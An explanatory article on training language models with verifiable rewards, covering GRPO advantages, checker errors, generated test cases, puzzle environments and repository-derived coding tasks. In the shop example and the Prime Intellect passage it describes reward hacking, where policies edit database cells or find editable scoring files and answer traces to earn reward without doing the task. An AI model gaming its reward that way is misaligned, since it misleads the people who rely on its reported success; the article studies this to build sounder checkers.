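# Extending verifiable rewards with generated environments, tasks and checkers

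## What is a verifiable reward, and why do so few tasks have one?

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards trains a large language model on tasks whose results a computer program can score. The model attempts each task several times, the program marks each attempt right or wrong, and training makes attempts like the right ones more likely. In mathematics, the program compares the final answer with an answer key, and in programming, it runs the model's code against a set of tests. The method's main limit is its supply of tasks, because most of the work people want from a language model comes without such a program. Since 2025, researchers and AI companies have tried to increase that supply by having language models write the tasks, the simulated software in which to carry them out, and the scoring programs.

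*Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies, traces the method's name to Tülu 3, a training recipe that the Allen Institute for AI published in 2024. It credits DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model that the Chinese company DeepSeek released in January 2025, with making the method popular. Before then, the reward usually came from a second neural network trained to predict which answers people prefer. A verifiable reward replaces that network with a program. It takes little compute and needs no human annotation, and researchers widely assumed that a model could not easily game it.

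### The training loop

The policy is the language model being trained, and a rollout is one complete attempt at a task. For each task, the policy produces a group of rollouts, often 8, 16 or 64, which differ because the model picks its words partly at random. A program called the checker then gives each rollout a reward *r*, here 1 for success and 0 for failure.

What happens next depends on the algorithm. A common choice is group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which DeepSeek introduced in an earlier paper, DeepSeekMath, according to the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025). GRPO compares each rollout only with the others in its group, through a number called the advantage:

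*A* = (*r* − mean) / standard deviation

Both the mean and the standard deviation refer to the rewards of that one group. (In the version that Li, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Environment Engineering for Large Language Models*, give, the standard deviation is the population one, and a tiny constant in the denominator prevents division by zero.)

Suppose 2 rollouts out of 8 succeed. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is √(0.25 × 0.75), or about 0.433. Each success gets an advantage of 0.75 / 0.433, about +1.73, and each failure gets −0.25 / 0.433, about −0.58. The update makes the text in the successful rollouts more probable and the text in the failed ones less probable. Every piece of text in a rollout gets the same advantage, so if a rollout of forty actions goes wrong at the last one, all forty get −0.58.

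If all eight rollouts succeed, every reward equals the mean and every advantage is zero. The same holds if all eight fail. The policy learns nothing from either group, however much computing time the rollouts took. Between the extremes the arithmetic looks like this:

| Successes out of 8 | Advantage of a success | Advantage of a failure | Average size of advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | none | 0 | 0 |
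| 1 | +2.65 | −0.38 | 0.66 |
| 2 | +1.73 | −0.58 | 0.87 |
| 4 | +1.00 | −1.00 | 1.00 |
| 7 | +0.38 | −2.65 | 0.66 |
| 8 | 0 | none | 0 |

Dividing by the standard deviation favours tasks with nearly uniform results, as the textbook points out, because a lone success gets a large advantage. But the group's total signal is proportional to √(*p*(1 − *p*)), where *p* is the policy's chance of success, so it peaks when the policy succeeds half the time and shrinks as *p* approaches 0 or 1.

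Training therefore leaves a model with fewer tasks it can still learn from. A model that solves a task 95% of the time will succeed on all eight attempts in about two out of three groups of eight. Kim, Shrestha and colleagues (2026), in *Training Reasoning Models on Saturated Problems via Failure-Prefix Conditioning*, measured this effect with a small model (1.5 billion parameters) and MATH, a standard set of about 7,500 training questions. The model answered 2,455 of the questions correctly in all 128 tries, and another 2,147 in at least 121. Further training on the full set raised its average score on five mathematics benchmarks by 0.3 points, from 40.6 to 40.9. Training on 2,147 new questions that it solved about half the time raised the score by 3.4 points.

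Tasks that a model already solves almost every time can still be useful for training. Kim and colleagues also made the model resume from the opening of one of its own rare wrong attempts, which restored a mixture of successes and failures and raised the score by 3.9 points, slightly more than the fresh questions did. In *Save Your Saturated Data*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) asked the policy for deliberately wrong solutions and placed two of them in each group of eight. A model with 4 billion parameters trained this way averaged 41.2 over eight benchmarks, compared with 38.7 for ordinary GRPO on the same questions. Both experiments used small models and mathematics questions that already had answer keys. Such methods can get more training out of checkable tasks, but they cannot supply a checker for kinds of work that lack one.

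### A small example: the shop

Imagine a shop's database in which order 17, for a $40 kettle, is marked "paid" and the refunds table is empty. The policy has tools to look up an order, cancel an order, issue a refund and message a customer. Its instruction is "cancel order 17 and refund it".

The environment consists of the database, the tools and the rules that determine what each tool does. A task consists of an instruction, a starting state of the environment and a way to score the result, so one shop can support hundreds of tasks. The checker here is a query that runs on the database once the policy has finished. It returns 1 if order 17 has the status "cancelled" and the refunds table holds exactly one row for order 17, with the amount $40. Otherwise it returns 0. A policy that looks up three wrong orders first still gets the full reward, because the checker examines only the final state.

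This query is wrong in two ways. Suppose the policy cancels order 17 and refunds the $40, but also cancels order 18, which is another customer's order. The query reads only the rows for order 17, so it returns 1. This is a false positive, a wrong result that the checker accepts. If the policy instead refunds the kettle in two payments of $25 and $15, the customer has all the money back, but the query finds two rows where it requires one and returns 0, which is a false negative because the result was correct.

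The advantage formula passes both errors on to the policy. In the group with 2 real successes out of 8, if the checker also accepts one wrong rollout, that rollout's advantage rises from −0.58 to +1.29, and the advantage of each real success falls from +1.73 to +1.29. If the checker instead rejects one of the two real successes, the rejected rollout's advantage falls to −0.38, and training pushes the policy away from a correct rollout.

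Gupta and Joshi define a checker's false-positive rate as the share of wrong results that it accepts, and its false-negative rate as the share of correct results that it rejects. On hard tasks, even a checker with a low false-positive rate can give most of its rewards to wrong results, because most attempts fail. If a policy succeeds 2% of the time and the checker accepts 5% of its failures, about 7 in 10 rewards go to wrong results, even if the checker accepts every correct one.

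Some false positives are accidents, like the cancellation of order 18. Others become more frequent because training rewards the policy for them. Earning the reward without doing the intended task is called reward hacking. If one of the shop's tools allowed direct edits to the tables, the policy could write "cancelled" and "$40" into the right cells without any money leaving the shop's account, and the query would return 1. Prime Intellect, a company that hosts training environments, describes real cases from its own runs in *Scaling Agentic RL* (2026). Policies found files they could edit or traces of the expected answer because they worked in the same container as the scoring program.

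### The gate

Two quick tests, together called the gate, remove many broken tasks before training. They need a reference solution, which the task's maker takes to be correct. For the shop, this is two tool calls, one that cancels order 17 and one that refunds $40. The maker runs the checker on the untouched starting state, where it must return 0, and again after the reference solution, where it must return 1. A task that fails either test stays out of the training set.

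It catches ordinary mistakes. For example, the checker rejects the reference solution if the query looks for "canceled" while the tool writes "cancelled". The checker can also accept the shop's initial state, before anyone has done anything, because the generated data already marks order 17 as cancelled and refunded.

Such mistakes can be common. Prime Intellect put several public collections of programming tasks through a gate of this kind, repeating failed runs up to ten times to separate unreliable tests from broken ones. It kept 4,522 of the 4,578 tasks in R2E-Gym, a collection from Berkeley, but only 2,232 of the 4,703 in Multi-SWE, from ByteDance. Some of the rejected Multi-SWE tasks had counted as solved before anyone changed the code.

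But the gate tests the checker on only two results, and a policy can produce thousands of others. The faulty shop query passes because it scores the untouched shop 0 and the reference solution 1, and the gate doesn't test it on order 18 or the split refund. Prime Intellect makes the same point about false negatives in programming. The programmer who wrote the original bug fix often wrote the tests too, and they may require a particular error message or the name of an internal function. An equally good fix can then fail tests that the original is bound to pass.

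### Why supply is short

Language models first learn from the enormous amount of text on the internet. *RL Environments and RL for Science* (Kourabi and Patel, 2026) observes that no comparable stock of tasks exists for reinforcement learning, so developers must build most of them from scratch. A web page that explains how to cancel an order, for example, lacks the database, tools and query that a task needs. Benchmarks include these things, but according to *Environment Scaling for Agentic RL* (Zhang, 2026), they usually have only a few dozen to a few hundred hand-written tasks, which is enough to evaluate a model but far too few to train one.

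The best public account of what environments and tasks cost to build is Barber and Denain's early 2026 report, published by the research group Epoch AI and based on interviews with 18 people at AI companies and at firms that sell environments. Most tasks cost between $200 and $2,000, though an especially complex software task can occasionally reach $20,000. Barber and Denain cite Kourabi and Patel's figure of about $20,000 for a replica of a website in which a policy can practise clicking and typing. One interviewee mentioned around $300,000 for a faithful copy of a product like the workplace chat program Slack. A buyer who wants exclusive use pays four to five times as much. According to Kourabi and Patel, DeepSeek used 24,667 programming tasks from GitHub for its V3.2 model. Buying that many tasks at $200 to $2,000 each would cost between about $5 million and $49 million.

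Quality control is apparently a bigger constraint than money. Barber and Denain cite a press report that Anthropic had discussed spending over $1 billion on environments within a year, and investors keep funding the companies that sell them. Dina (2026), in *Bespoke Labs raises $40M to train reliable AI agents*, reported one such round in July. The interviewees named quality control as the bottleneck. They said experts are fairly easy to find, but somebody has to supervise them, confirm that they aren't simply handing the work to a language model, and revise each checker many times to guard against reward hacking. Tasks also need to be suitably difficult. Several interviewees wanted the policy to succeed at least 2 or 3% of the time, and one suggested retiring a task once the success rate reaches about 70%, which is consistent with how the advantage is calculated.

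These prices are recollections from a private market, and some come from people who sell high-quality tasks. They also cover tasks that a language model scores, which Barber and Denain include. The order of magnitude is probably right, because buyers and sellers gave similar ranges.

Generating tasks with language models seems an obvious solution, but Erdil, Barnett and Besiroglu (2025), whose company Mechanize sells carefully built tasks, argued early on that it would be a false economy. In *Cheap RL tasks will waste compute*, they projected that each use of a task would soon take 64 rollouts of 500,000 tokens (word fragments) each. At $15 per million tokens, that comes to $480, or $2,400 if the task is used five times. They argued that a developer spending that much on computing should not save on the task itself, and they expected task prices to rise to a few thousand dollars. The usual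 price range in Barber and Denain's interviews a few months later was still below that forecast. The argument also assumes that a cheap task is a poor one. It loses most of its force if a language model can write a sound checker for a few dollars, but it holds if the model's checkers are often wrong, because the developer then wastes the computing budget.

### What no query can score

Suppose the shop's instruction also asked for an apology, as in "cancel order 17, refund it, and send the customer a considerate apology". A query can confirm that a message went to the right address, but it takes a reader to assess whether the message is considerate. In training, that reader is usually a judge, a second language model that scores the rollout, often against a written list of criteria called a rubric. Zhang describes judges as less work to write than programs and easier to hack. Customer-service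 environments often need both a query to check the database and a judge to score the conversation.

Much paid work is more like the apology than the refund. OpenAI's GDPval benchmark, as Kourabi and Patel describe it, draws more than 1,000 tasks from 44 occupations, including making slides for a resort and cutting commercials from stock footage. Human experts grade each task by choosing between the model's work and a professional's. The coverage gap consists of valuable tasks like these, which no checker can score, so judges or people have to grade them.

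If language models generate training tasks, can the checkers they write be trusted when a gate tests each one on so few results? And how much of the coverage gap can such checkers fill? The second question depends partly on the first, because it is easy to write a query that is supposed to measure considerateness but, for instance, only searches the message for the word "sorry".

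## How does a model write the checker for a coding problem or a puzzle?

Coding exercises and logic puzzles are the simplest tasks for which a language model can write a checker. Each task fits on a page and needs no simulated shop or website, and the checker is one short program. For a coding exercise, the checker runs the policy's program on a set of inputs and compares the results with the expected outputs. For a puzzle, it checks the answer against the rules.

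Suppose the task is to find the largest total of any run of neighbouring numbers in a list of up to 100,000 whole numbers. For the list 2, −5, 4, 3, the answer is 7. One easy mistake is to write a program that starts with a best total of zero and replaces it only when it finds a larger total. Given a list of negative numbers, that program answers 0, although the right answer is the number closest to zero. Another is to write a program that adds up every possible run. Its answers are right, but a list of 100,000 numbers has about 5 billion runs, so the program will exceed any normal time limit. Both programs pass if the tests are a few short lists that mix positive and negative numbers. To catch them, the checker needs a list of negative numbers and a very long list, each with the correct output.

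### Finding inputs that break bad programs

The most direct method is to ask a language model for complete tests, each with an input and an expected output. *ACECODER* (Zeng, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) did this for 124,006 questions from public code datasets. GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, rewrote each question as a clean exercise and wrote about 20 tests for it. Many of these tests were wrong, so the researchers had a stronger model, Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct, write one solution to each exercise. They deleted every test that this solution failed, then dropped exercises with fewer than five tests left. This left 87,149 exercises and 1.38 million tests, about 60% of the original tests.

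This filter keeps the tests that agree with a single program, the stronger model's solution, even where that program is wrong. If the solution wrongly returns 0 for a list of negative numbers, the filter deletes a correct test and keeps one that expects 0.

Zeng, Jiang and colleagues then trained three models with 7 billion parameters on the hardest quarter of the exercises. A program earned a reward of 1 if it passed every test.

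| Starting model | Average over all benchmarks | HumanEval+ (short exercises) | LiveCodeBench (contest problems) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder base | 44.4 → 52.3 | 53.0 → 78.0 | 28.7 → 28.5 |
| Qwen2.5-Instruct | 49.6 → 50.9 | 73.2 → 77.4 | 29.0 → 30.1 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-Instruct | 55.2 → 55.9 | 86.0 → 84.8 | 34.2 → 34.9 |

Only the base model, which had not yet learned to follow instructions, improved much, and mostly on short exercises. Some of that gain probably came from learning to answer in the expected form. The training made almost no difference on contest problems. The tests worked better as a reward than a neural network that the researchers had trained to predict test results. With that network as the reward, the base model averaged only 49.1, which Zeng, Jiang and colleagues say may be due to reward hacking.

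Contest problems need large inputs, which a language model can produce by writing a short program, since it cannot reliably type out a list of 100,000 numbers itself. *Reinforcement Learning for Code Optimization* (2026) gives a typical prompt. The model receives the problem and one correct human solution, and must write a program with four functions that generate edge cases, large inputs, small inputs and inputs like the published samples. Each call to a function returns a new random input.

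Random inputs still miss some slow programs. *HARDTESTGEN* (He, Choi and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a problem that asks for the sum of the distances from every node in a tree to the root. A naive program walks each path separately. Random trees are shallow, so this is fast enough on them, and the program runs out of time only if the tree is one long chain.

Their method, which produced a dataset called HardTests, therefore builds inputs in several ways. GPT-4o writes ten small inputs and a program that generates random ones. If the problem has only a few possible answers, such as yes and no, GPT-4o writes a separate generator for each, so that the tests don't all have the answer "yes". Finally, it describes several flawed solutions, works out when each would fail, and writes generators for those cases. For the run-of-numbers exercise, this last step should produce the list of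 negatives and the very long list. GPT-4o also writes a validator, a program that discards inputs that break the problem's stated limits.

He, Choi and colleagues took the expected outputs from programs written by people. They collected problems from 13 contest websites, and 68% of the problems came with at least one correct human-written program. They ran up to eight such programs on every input and accepted the outputs if two programs agreed on more than 90% of the inputs. For 25.4% of the problems, a plain comparison of outputs would reject correct answers, for example because the order of a list doesn't matter, so GPT-4o wrote a special comparison function. The final dataset has 26,600 problems. GPT-4o's work cost an average of 23 cents per problem. Barber and Denain's interviewees gave a price of $200 to $2,000 for a purchased task, but here the problems and solutions were free.

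To measure the quality of the tests, He, Choi and colleagues had models write programs for 1,253 problems and obtained the true verdict on each program from official tests or the contest website. Precision is the share of accepted programs that are really correct, and recall is the share of correct programs that the tests accept. These are the results for programs by Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, averaged over four levels of difficulty, with TACO and CodeContests, two older datasets, for comparison:

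| Tests | Precision | Precision, hardest level | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| TACO | 61.0% | 17.8% | 79.0% |
| CodeContests | 51.6% | 10.8% | 86.0% |
| HardTests, typed inputs only | 42.4% | 8.0% | 92.3% |
| … with random generators added | 64.7% | 47.7% | 92.0% |
| … with inputs aimed at flawed programs added | 79.2% | 55.9% | 91.7% |

If a model only writes test inputs directly, 92% of the programs that pass on the hardest problems are wrong. Adding generators and targeted inputs removes most of these false positives and rejects hardly any additional correct programs. But even with the full set of tests, 44% of the rewards on the hardest problems would go to wrong programs, because the small model that wrote the programs rarely solves these problems. HardTests' advantage also depends on who wrote the programs. On human submissions, it had slightly lower precision than TACO (79.1% against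 81.5%), though much higher recall. Human submissions are less likely to fail because they are too slow, and slow programs are what the large inputs catch best.

Better tests also seem to make better rewards. He, Choi and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B twice on the same 5,000 or so problems, once with the HardTests tests and once with TACO's. On 105 new problems, the success rate on a single attempt rose from 38.5% to 39.4% with HardTests and fell to 37.0% with TACO. The share of problems solved at least once in ten attempts rose from 56.2% to 64.8% with HardTests and to 57.1% with TACO. The difference between HardTests and TACO over ten attempts amounts to eight problems, so the experiment is stronger evidence that better tests help than of how much they help.

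### Agreement voting

If a model invents the problem as well, there is no human solution to supply the expected outputs. *rStar-Coder* (2025), from Microsoft Research Asia, uses a vote instead. GPT-4o wrote 1,565,632 new problems modelled on 37,754 human ones, along with a generator and a validator for the inputs. QwQ-32B, a reasoning model from Alibaba, then wrote 16 solutions to each problem, and every solution ran on the same 50 or more inputs. If at least 60% of the solutions (40% for problems modelled on difficult contest questions) gave identical outputs on all the inputs, those outputs became the expected ones.

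Only 380,560 problems, or 24%, remained. The vote removed both problems that made no sense and problems that QwQ-32B could not solve, with no way to distinguish between them.

The vote should work because correct programs must agree with one another, while wrong programs usually go wrong in different ways. In a test on 64 human-written problems with known solutions, the vote gave the right output for 96.8% of 3,150 inputs. GPT-4o, asked directly for inputs and outputs together, was right 12.7% of the time.

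That accuracy is per input, but a checker that requires a program to pass every test will reject every correct program if even one expected output is wrong. If the errors fell at random, about 80% of problems with 50 tests would have at least one wrong output. If the errors came in blocks, because the majority misunderstood a whole problem, about 2 problems in 64 would be affected. Blocks are more plausible, since the vote requires agreement on all inputs at once. The accuracy was also measured on human-written problems, which are presumably clearer than the ones GPT-4o generates.

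Voting is most likely to go wrong when the problem is unclear. Suppose the run-of-numbers exercise doesn't specify whether an empty run, with a total of zero, is allowed. Sixteen solutions from the same model are not independent, and twelve of them might allow it. The expected output for a list of negatives is then 0, and the checker rejects a policy's solution if it requires at least one number in the run. A shared bug has the same effect. Voting can also produce correct outputs for useless tests. If no input contains only negative numbers, the good and bad programs agree on every test, and the agreement looks like evidence of quality. When a problem has several right answers, correct programs may each return a different one and so appear to disagree.

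Voting also favours easy problems. Suppose the model's wrong programs never agree with one another, so a problem passes only if at least 10 of its 16 solutions are correct. A problem the model solves 80% of the time then passes 97% of the time, one it solves half the time passes 23% of the time, and one it solves 30% of the time almost never passes. Lowering the threshold to 40% means 7 solutions are enough, which raises the 23% to 77%, but 7 out of 16 is not a majority. The problems that pass can still teach a weaker model, but they offer much less to one as strong as the model that wrote the solutions.

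*rStar-Coder* reports large gains from training on its data, such as a rise from 17.4% to 57.3% on LiveCodeBench for Qwen2.5-Coder-7B. But the model was trained to imitate QwQ-32B's solutions, without reinforcement learning, so the result is weak evidence of how well the tests would work as rewards. In a comparison that changed only the test inputs, training on 150,000 invented problems led to a score of 44.6% when generator programs produced the inputs and 42.9% when GPT-4o wrote them directly. Training on human-written problems alone led to 49.7%, higher than the 46.8% from ten times as many invented ones.

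### Training the test writer

Without specific training, models are not especially good at finding bugs. In *Can LLMs Generate High-Quality Test Cases for Algorithm Problems?* (2025), Qwen3-32B scored 52.2 at writing tests to catch programs that give wrong answers, but only 21.2 for programs that are too slow. Human experts did much better than the best models of the time.

Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Co-Evolving LLM Coder and Unit Tester via Reinforcement Learning*, trained one model to do both jobs, a method they call CURE. For each problem, the model writes 16 programs and 16 tests, and every program runs against every test. A few trusted tests that came with the problem determine which programs are correct. The model earns a reward for each program according to how many trusted tests it passes. The reward for a new test depends on the programs:

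- If every correct program passes the test, the reward is the number of wrong programs that fail it.
- If any correct program fails the test, the reward is minus the number of wrong programs that pass it.

Suppose 6 of the 16 programs are correct. A test that all 6 pass and that catches 7 of the 10 wrong programs gets a reward of +7. A trivial test that every program passes gets 0. A mistaken test that rejects the correct programs and accepts 3 wrong ones gets −3. A reward based only on whether correct programs pass would encourage trivial tests, and in Wang and colleagues' comparison, that simpler reward left more wrong programs undetected.

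The reward comes from a calculation about voting with tests. Let *p* be the share of generated tests that are right, *a* the chance that a wrong program passes a right test, and *b* the chance that a wrong program passes a wrong test. Then define

*μ* = *p*(1 − *a*) − (1 − *p*)*b*

If *μ* is above zero, a correct program will almost certainly pass more tests than a wrong one once there are enough tests. With *p* = 0.3, *a* = 0.4 and *b* = 0.1, *μ* is 0.18 − 0.07 = 0.11, so voting works even though 70% of the tests are mistaken. The proof assumes that the tests are independent, but tests from a model that has misread the question are not. The proof also applies only to ranking programs by the number of tests they pass. A mistaken test that no program passes doesn't affect the ranking, and CURE gives it 0, the same as a trivial test. But a checker that requires every test to pass would reject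 every program if it included such a test.

Training Qwen2.5 models with 7 and 14 billion parameters on 4,500 problems raised the share of correct tests by an average of 37.8 percentage points over five benchmarks. The share of correct programs rose by 5.3 points, and by 9.0 points when the model wrote 16 programs and kept the one that passed the most of the model's own tests. In another experiment, a 14-billion-parameter model was trained using tests from a trained 4-billion-parameter model as the reward, and the gains were similar to those from human tests. This is the best evidence here that generated tests can replace human ones as a reward, although the model that wrote the tests had learned from human tests.

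Much of the work of 2026 checks the generated tests by running them on programs known to be wrong. Contest websites hold many submissions already marked right or wrong, which allow a far stricter check than one reference solution and one untouched starting state. *CodeContests-O* (2026) runs a first set of tests on both kinds of submission, shows the model where the tests' verdicts differ from the known ones, and has it revise the input generator until the tests accept enough of the correct programs and reject enough of the wrong ones. *CodeHacker* (2026) generates tests meant to break wrong solutions, and tried this on 2,000 problems, half of which need a special program to compare outputs. *Robust Code RL via Faulty-Code-Driven Test case Synthesis and Dense Reward Shaping* (2026) found that the tests in a large existing dataset were so similar that they limited what a policy could learn,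 and it uses faulty programs to produce new ones.

*Two-Stage Reinforcement Learning for Sound and Adversarial Test Generation in Code LLMs* (2026) trains the test writer to produce tests that the reference solution passes and plausible wrong programs fail. Problems invented by a model have no marked submissions to learn from, so *X-Coder* (2026), much like *rStar-Coder*, checks generated solutions and generated tests against each other. A mistake shared by the solutions and the tests can still go undetected.

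### Why a puzzle can be easier to check than to solve

All these methods need the right output, so a person or a model must first solve the problem. For many puzzles, a checker can test an answer without having the solution.

Suppose a school must fit six exams, A to F, into three time slots: morning, afternoon and evening. Some students take two of the exams, so eight pairs must not share a slot: AB, AC, BC, BD, CE, DE, DF and EF. There are 3⁶ = 729 ways to assign the slots. Suppose the policy puts A and D in the morning, B and E in the afternoon, and C and F in the evening. The checker goes through the eight pairs, finds that the two exams in each pair are in different slots, and returns 1. With 60 exams there would be about 4 × 10²⁸ possible timetables, but the checker would still need only one comparison per pair.

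This checker is better than an answer key because the six-exam puzzle has 18 valid timetables, and a key that lists one of them would reject the other 17. The puzzle's author also doesn't need to solve it to know that a solution exists. A generator can assign the exams to slots at random, choose forbidden pairs only from exams in different slots, and then hide the assignment. Similarly, a program can make a Sudoku by blanking out cells in a completed grid. *RLVE* (Zeng, Ivison and colleagues, 2025) applies the idea to calculus. The program picks a function, differentiates it, which is routine, and gives the policy the derivative to integrate, which can be very hard.

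A puzzle checker also avoids the main weakness of software tests, which is that they try only some of the inputs a program must handle. A timetable is a short list, so the checker can examine all of it. The checker can still have bugs. If it skips exams that are missing from the answer, a policy can leave out the ones that are hard to schedule and still get full marks. The gate might not catch this, because the checker might still reject an empty answer and accept the reference timetable.

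The advantage shrinks if the puzzle asks for the smallest possible number of slots. The comparisons are as quick as before, but the checker must also confirm that no shorter timetable exists, which may require solving the puzzle. In such cases the checker has another advantage because it can run code, while the policy has to reason in words. For example, a sorting program can check a sorted list instantly, but sorting a long list by hand is slow and error-prone.

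### Puzzles written by models and by people

In *RESYN*, He, Weir and colleagues (2026) had Claude 3.5 Sonnet write families of puzzles. They began with about 100 keywords, such as "graph coloring" and "time scheduling", and asked for eight environments per keyword. Each environment is a Python program that contains a generator that produces puzzles at a chosen difficulty, a function that turns each puzzle into a question in words, and a checker.

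Claude then reviewed the code. It checked whether the checker needed no stored answer or the puzzle was easy for a computer but not for a person, and it looked for unclear questions and loopholes. It could revise a rejected environment once. It then attempted the puzzles at five levels of difficulty, and the researchers kept an environment only if Claude's success rate fell significantly as the difficulty rose. This filter removes checkers that accept nearly everything or nothing, but it also removes valid puzzles that Claude can never solve, where easy checking is most useful. In the end, 418 environments remained.

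The researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 16,000 puzzles from these environments. Its score rose from 65.9% to 75.2% on BIG-Bench Hard, which has 23 kinds of reasoning task, and from 82.3% to 91.4% on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. On a harder successor to BIG-Bench Hard, it rose from 11.2% to 14.3%, though always giving the most common answer would score 13.1%. Some of the keywords came from showing Claude sample BIG-Bench Hard tasks, so that benchmark was not wholly unfamiliar material, and the GSM8K gain is better evidence of transfer.

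A further experiment by He, Weir and colleagues helps to explain the gains by comparing three sources of reward. Checkers led to a BIG-Bench Hard score of 75.2%, answers that Claude computed by writing and running code led to 74.9%, and answers that Claude reasoned out in words led to 68.8%. Using code made a clear difference, but checking an answer was hardly better than computing one. This only weakly supports the idea that the method succeeds because checking is easy, at least for puzzles that a program can solve.

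The other experiment varied the number of environments and kept the total at about 16,000 puzzles. The score was 71.2% with 25 environments, 69.9% with 100 and 75.2% with 400, so the results do not show a steady benefit from variety. Each score comes from one random choice of environments and one trained model, so chance could account for the dip at 100 or for part of the lead at 400.

People can also write the environments. *REASONING GYM* (Stojanovski, Stanley and colleagues, 2025) provides over 100 generators with matching checkers, covering algebra, logic, graphs and games. Training on its mathematics puzzles raised Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct's score on the MATH benchmark from 48.5% to 58.2%, but Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a similar-sized model from Meta, improved only from 45.1% to 46.2%. ReSyn's training results all come from one Qwen model, so its gains may not carry over to other model families.

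RLVE has 400 hand-built environments and adjusts their difficulty during training. Each environment starts at its easiest level. Once the policy solves at least 90% of the puzzles at the current top level, the program adds a harder one, and when the range grows too wide, it drops the easiest. In the exam puzzle, each new level might add one exam. The range has no upper limit, so training is less likely to produce groups of attempts that all succeed, from which the policy learns nothing. Stojanovski and colleagues saw a similar benefit in a small experiment on spelling words backwards. Their model learned faster and finished with a higher score when the words grew longer as it improved.

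Zeng, Ivison and colleagues tested RLVE on a 1.5-billion-parameter model that had already had more than 20,000 GPU hours of reinforcement learning and was no longer improving much. Training on the 400 environments raised its average over six reasoning benchmarks by 3.37 points, while continuing the original training raised it by 0.49 points and used over three times as much compute. Training on larger collections of environments also consistently improved results on 50 environments not used in training, which is stronger evidence that variety helps than ReSyn's three scores.

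Building environments by hand takes expert time but gives more control. RLVE's designers made sure that anyone who can solve a puzzle at one level can also solve the easier ones, whereas ReSyn relies on a statistical test of Claude's results. RLVE's designers could also choose puzzles whose answers are easy to check, without considering whether a particular model could solve them. Generating environments requires little more than a list of keywords, but the model reviews its own code, and He, Weir and colleagues acknowledge that some wrong rewards remain. So far ReSyn has 418 environments and RLVE has 400, although He, Weir and colleagues say their pipeline could make far more. The published gains don't show which approach is better, because the starting models and most of the benchmarks differ. A fair comparison would train the same model separately on each collection with the same amount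 of compute.

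## How are training tasks made from existing code repositories?

In contests, programmers write short new programs, but most programmers spend their time changing large existing ones. Open-source projects are well suited to making tasks of this second kind because they keep a public record of old bugs, the fixes and the tests that came with them. A repository holds a project's files and their history, recorded as a series of changes called commits. On GitHub, the best-known site for such projects, users report bugs in posts called issues. Programmers propose fixes in pull requests, which the project's maintainers review and merge.

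Researchers turn these records into tasks in two ways. One is to take a bug that somebody reported and fixed, restore the code to its state before the fix, and use the project's own tests as the checker. The other is to start from working code, or from a commit that has no issue, and have a language model write the missing bug, bug report or test.

A bug in aiohttp, a Python library for building web servers, can illustrate both routes. The library lets programmers name each address that a server answers, but it once refused names that contained both a dot and a colon, such as "test.test:test".

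### Working forward from a reported bug

Suppose a user reported this bug in an issue, and the maintainers merged a pull request that corrected the name check and added a test for it. The pipeline separates the pull request's changes to test files from its other changes. An agent, here a language model that can run commands, installs the project and its required libraries in a container. The container is an isolated system that gives every rollout the same starting point. The pipeline then adds the new test without the fix and runs all the project's tests, then adds the fix and runs them again.

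The new test fails without the fix and passes with it, which makes it a fail-to-pass test. The older tests that pass both times are pass-to-pass tests. The policy receives the issue and the code without the fix, and earns a reward of 1 if all the fail-to-pass tests now pass and all the pass-to-pass tests still do. Both kinds are necessary. A policy that deleted the name check would pass the new test but fail an older one that expects aiohttp to refuse nonsensical names. A patch (a set of changes to the code) that passes every test might still not satisfy the maintainers, who also care about how it is written.

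This procedure includes the gate, because the checker must reject the old code and accept the real fix. Humans also did most of the work on the checker, since programmers wrote the tests and the language model only has to get them running.

SWE-bench, a benchmark of 2,294 tasks from 12 Python projects, established the method for evaluating models. SWE-bench Verified contains 500 of these tasks that people judged clear and fair, and most of the results below are scores on it. The main obstacle to making more tasks was installing the projects. An old version of a project may work only with old versions of a dozen other libraries, and many of these combinations had to be worked out by hand for SWE-bench.

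### Working backward from a commit or from working code

Most commits have no corresponding issue. For *R2E-Gym*, Jain, Singh and colleagues (2025) had a language model write issues for such commits, including the one that fixed the aiohttp bug. They gave the model the commit message, the code change, the tests, and the tests' output before and after the fix, and told it to describe the failure without revealing the solution or mentioning the test files. The aiohttp issue it wrote includes the expected behaviour, the error message and a few lines of code that try to register "test.test:test". It reads much like a user's report, except that it opens by mentioning a merge of "branch '0.18'", which the model presumably took from the commit message.

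When a commit had no tests, a model that could see the correct fix wrote them. Seeing the fix probably matters. In a separate experiment, Jain and colleagues trained a model to write tests without seeing the fix, and typically fewer than 20% of its tests could distinguish correct patches from incorrect ones.

R2E-Gym kept only small commits, with at most five changed files and 100 edited lines outside the tests, and found working combinations of library versions partly by hand. This produced 8,135 tasks, more than 2.5 times as many as GitHub issues alone would have provided. Training used the 4,578 tasks from projects that don't appear in SWE-bench.

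*SWE-smith* (Yang, Lieret and colleagues, 2025) also uses artificial bugs. For aiohttp, it would start from the current version, in which "test.test:test" works. A model might rewrite the name check so that it accepts dots but not colons. If an existing test now fails, the bug becomes a task, with that test as the checker and the original function as the reference solution. Otherwise, the pipeline discards the bug. For each bug it keeps, another model writes the issue from the buggy change, the code of one failing test and the error output.

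The pipeline only has to install a project once, and can then break its functions one by one. Yang and colleagues made 50,137 tasks from 128 Python repositories, an average of almost 400 per repository, including 2,277 from the data library pandas. All the tasks from a repository share one container, so they take up 295 gigabytes in total. Separate containers for each task, as in SWE-bench, would take up an estimated 50 to 150 terabytes.

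The work took one researcher about 20 hours and cost $1,360, which included issue texts for only 10,000 of the bugs. Generating the remaining texts at 2.54 cents each would add about $1,000, bringing the total to under 5 cents per task. Barber and Denain's interviewees gave far higher prices, though usually for tasks designed by an expert. SWE-smith has kept growing, and Prime Intellect now counts 88,130 tasks in eight languages.

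Both teams had a stronger model attempt the tasks, used the tests to select the successful rollouts, and trained a weaker model to imitate them. R2E-Gym trained Qwen2.5-Coder-32B on 3,321 rollouts by Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which raised the model's score on SWE-bench Verified from 7.0% to 34.4%. SWE-smith trained the same Qwen model on 5,016 rollouts by the newer Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and it reached 40.2%.

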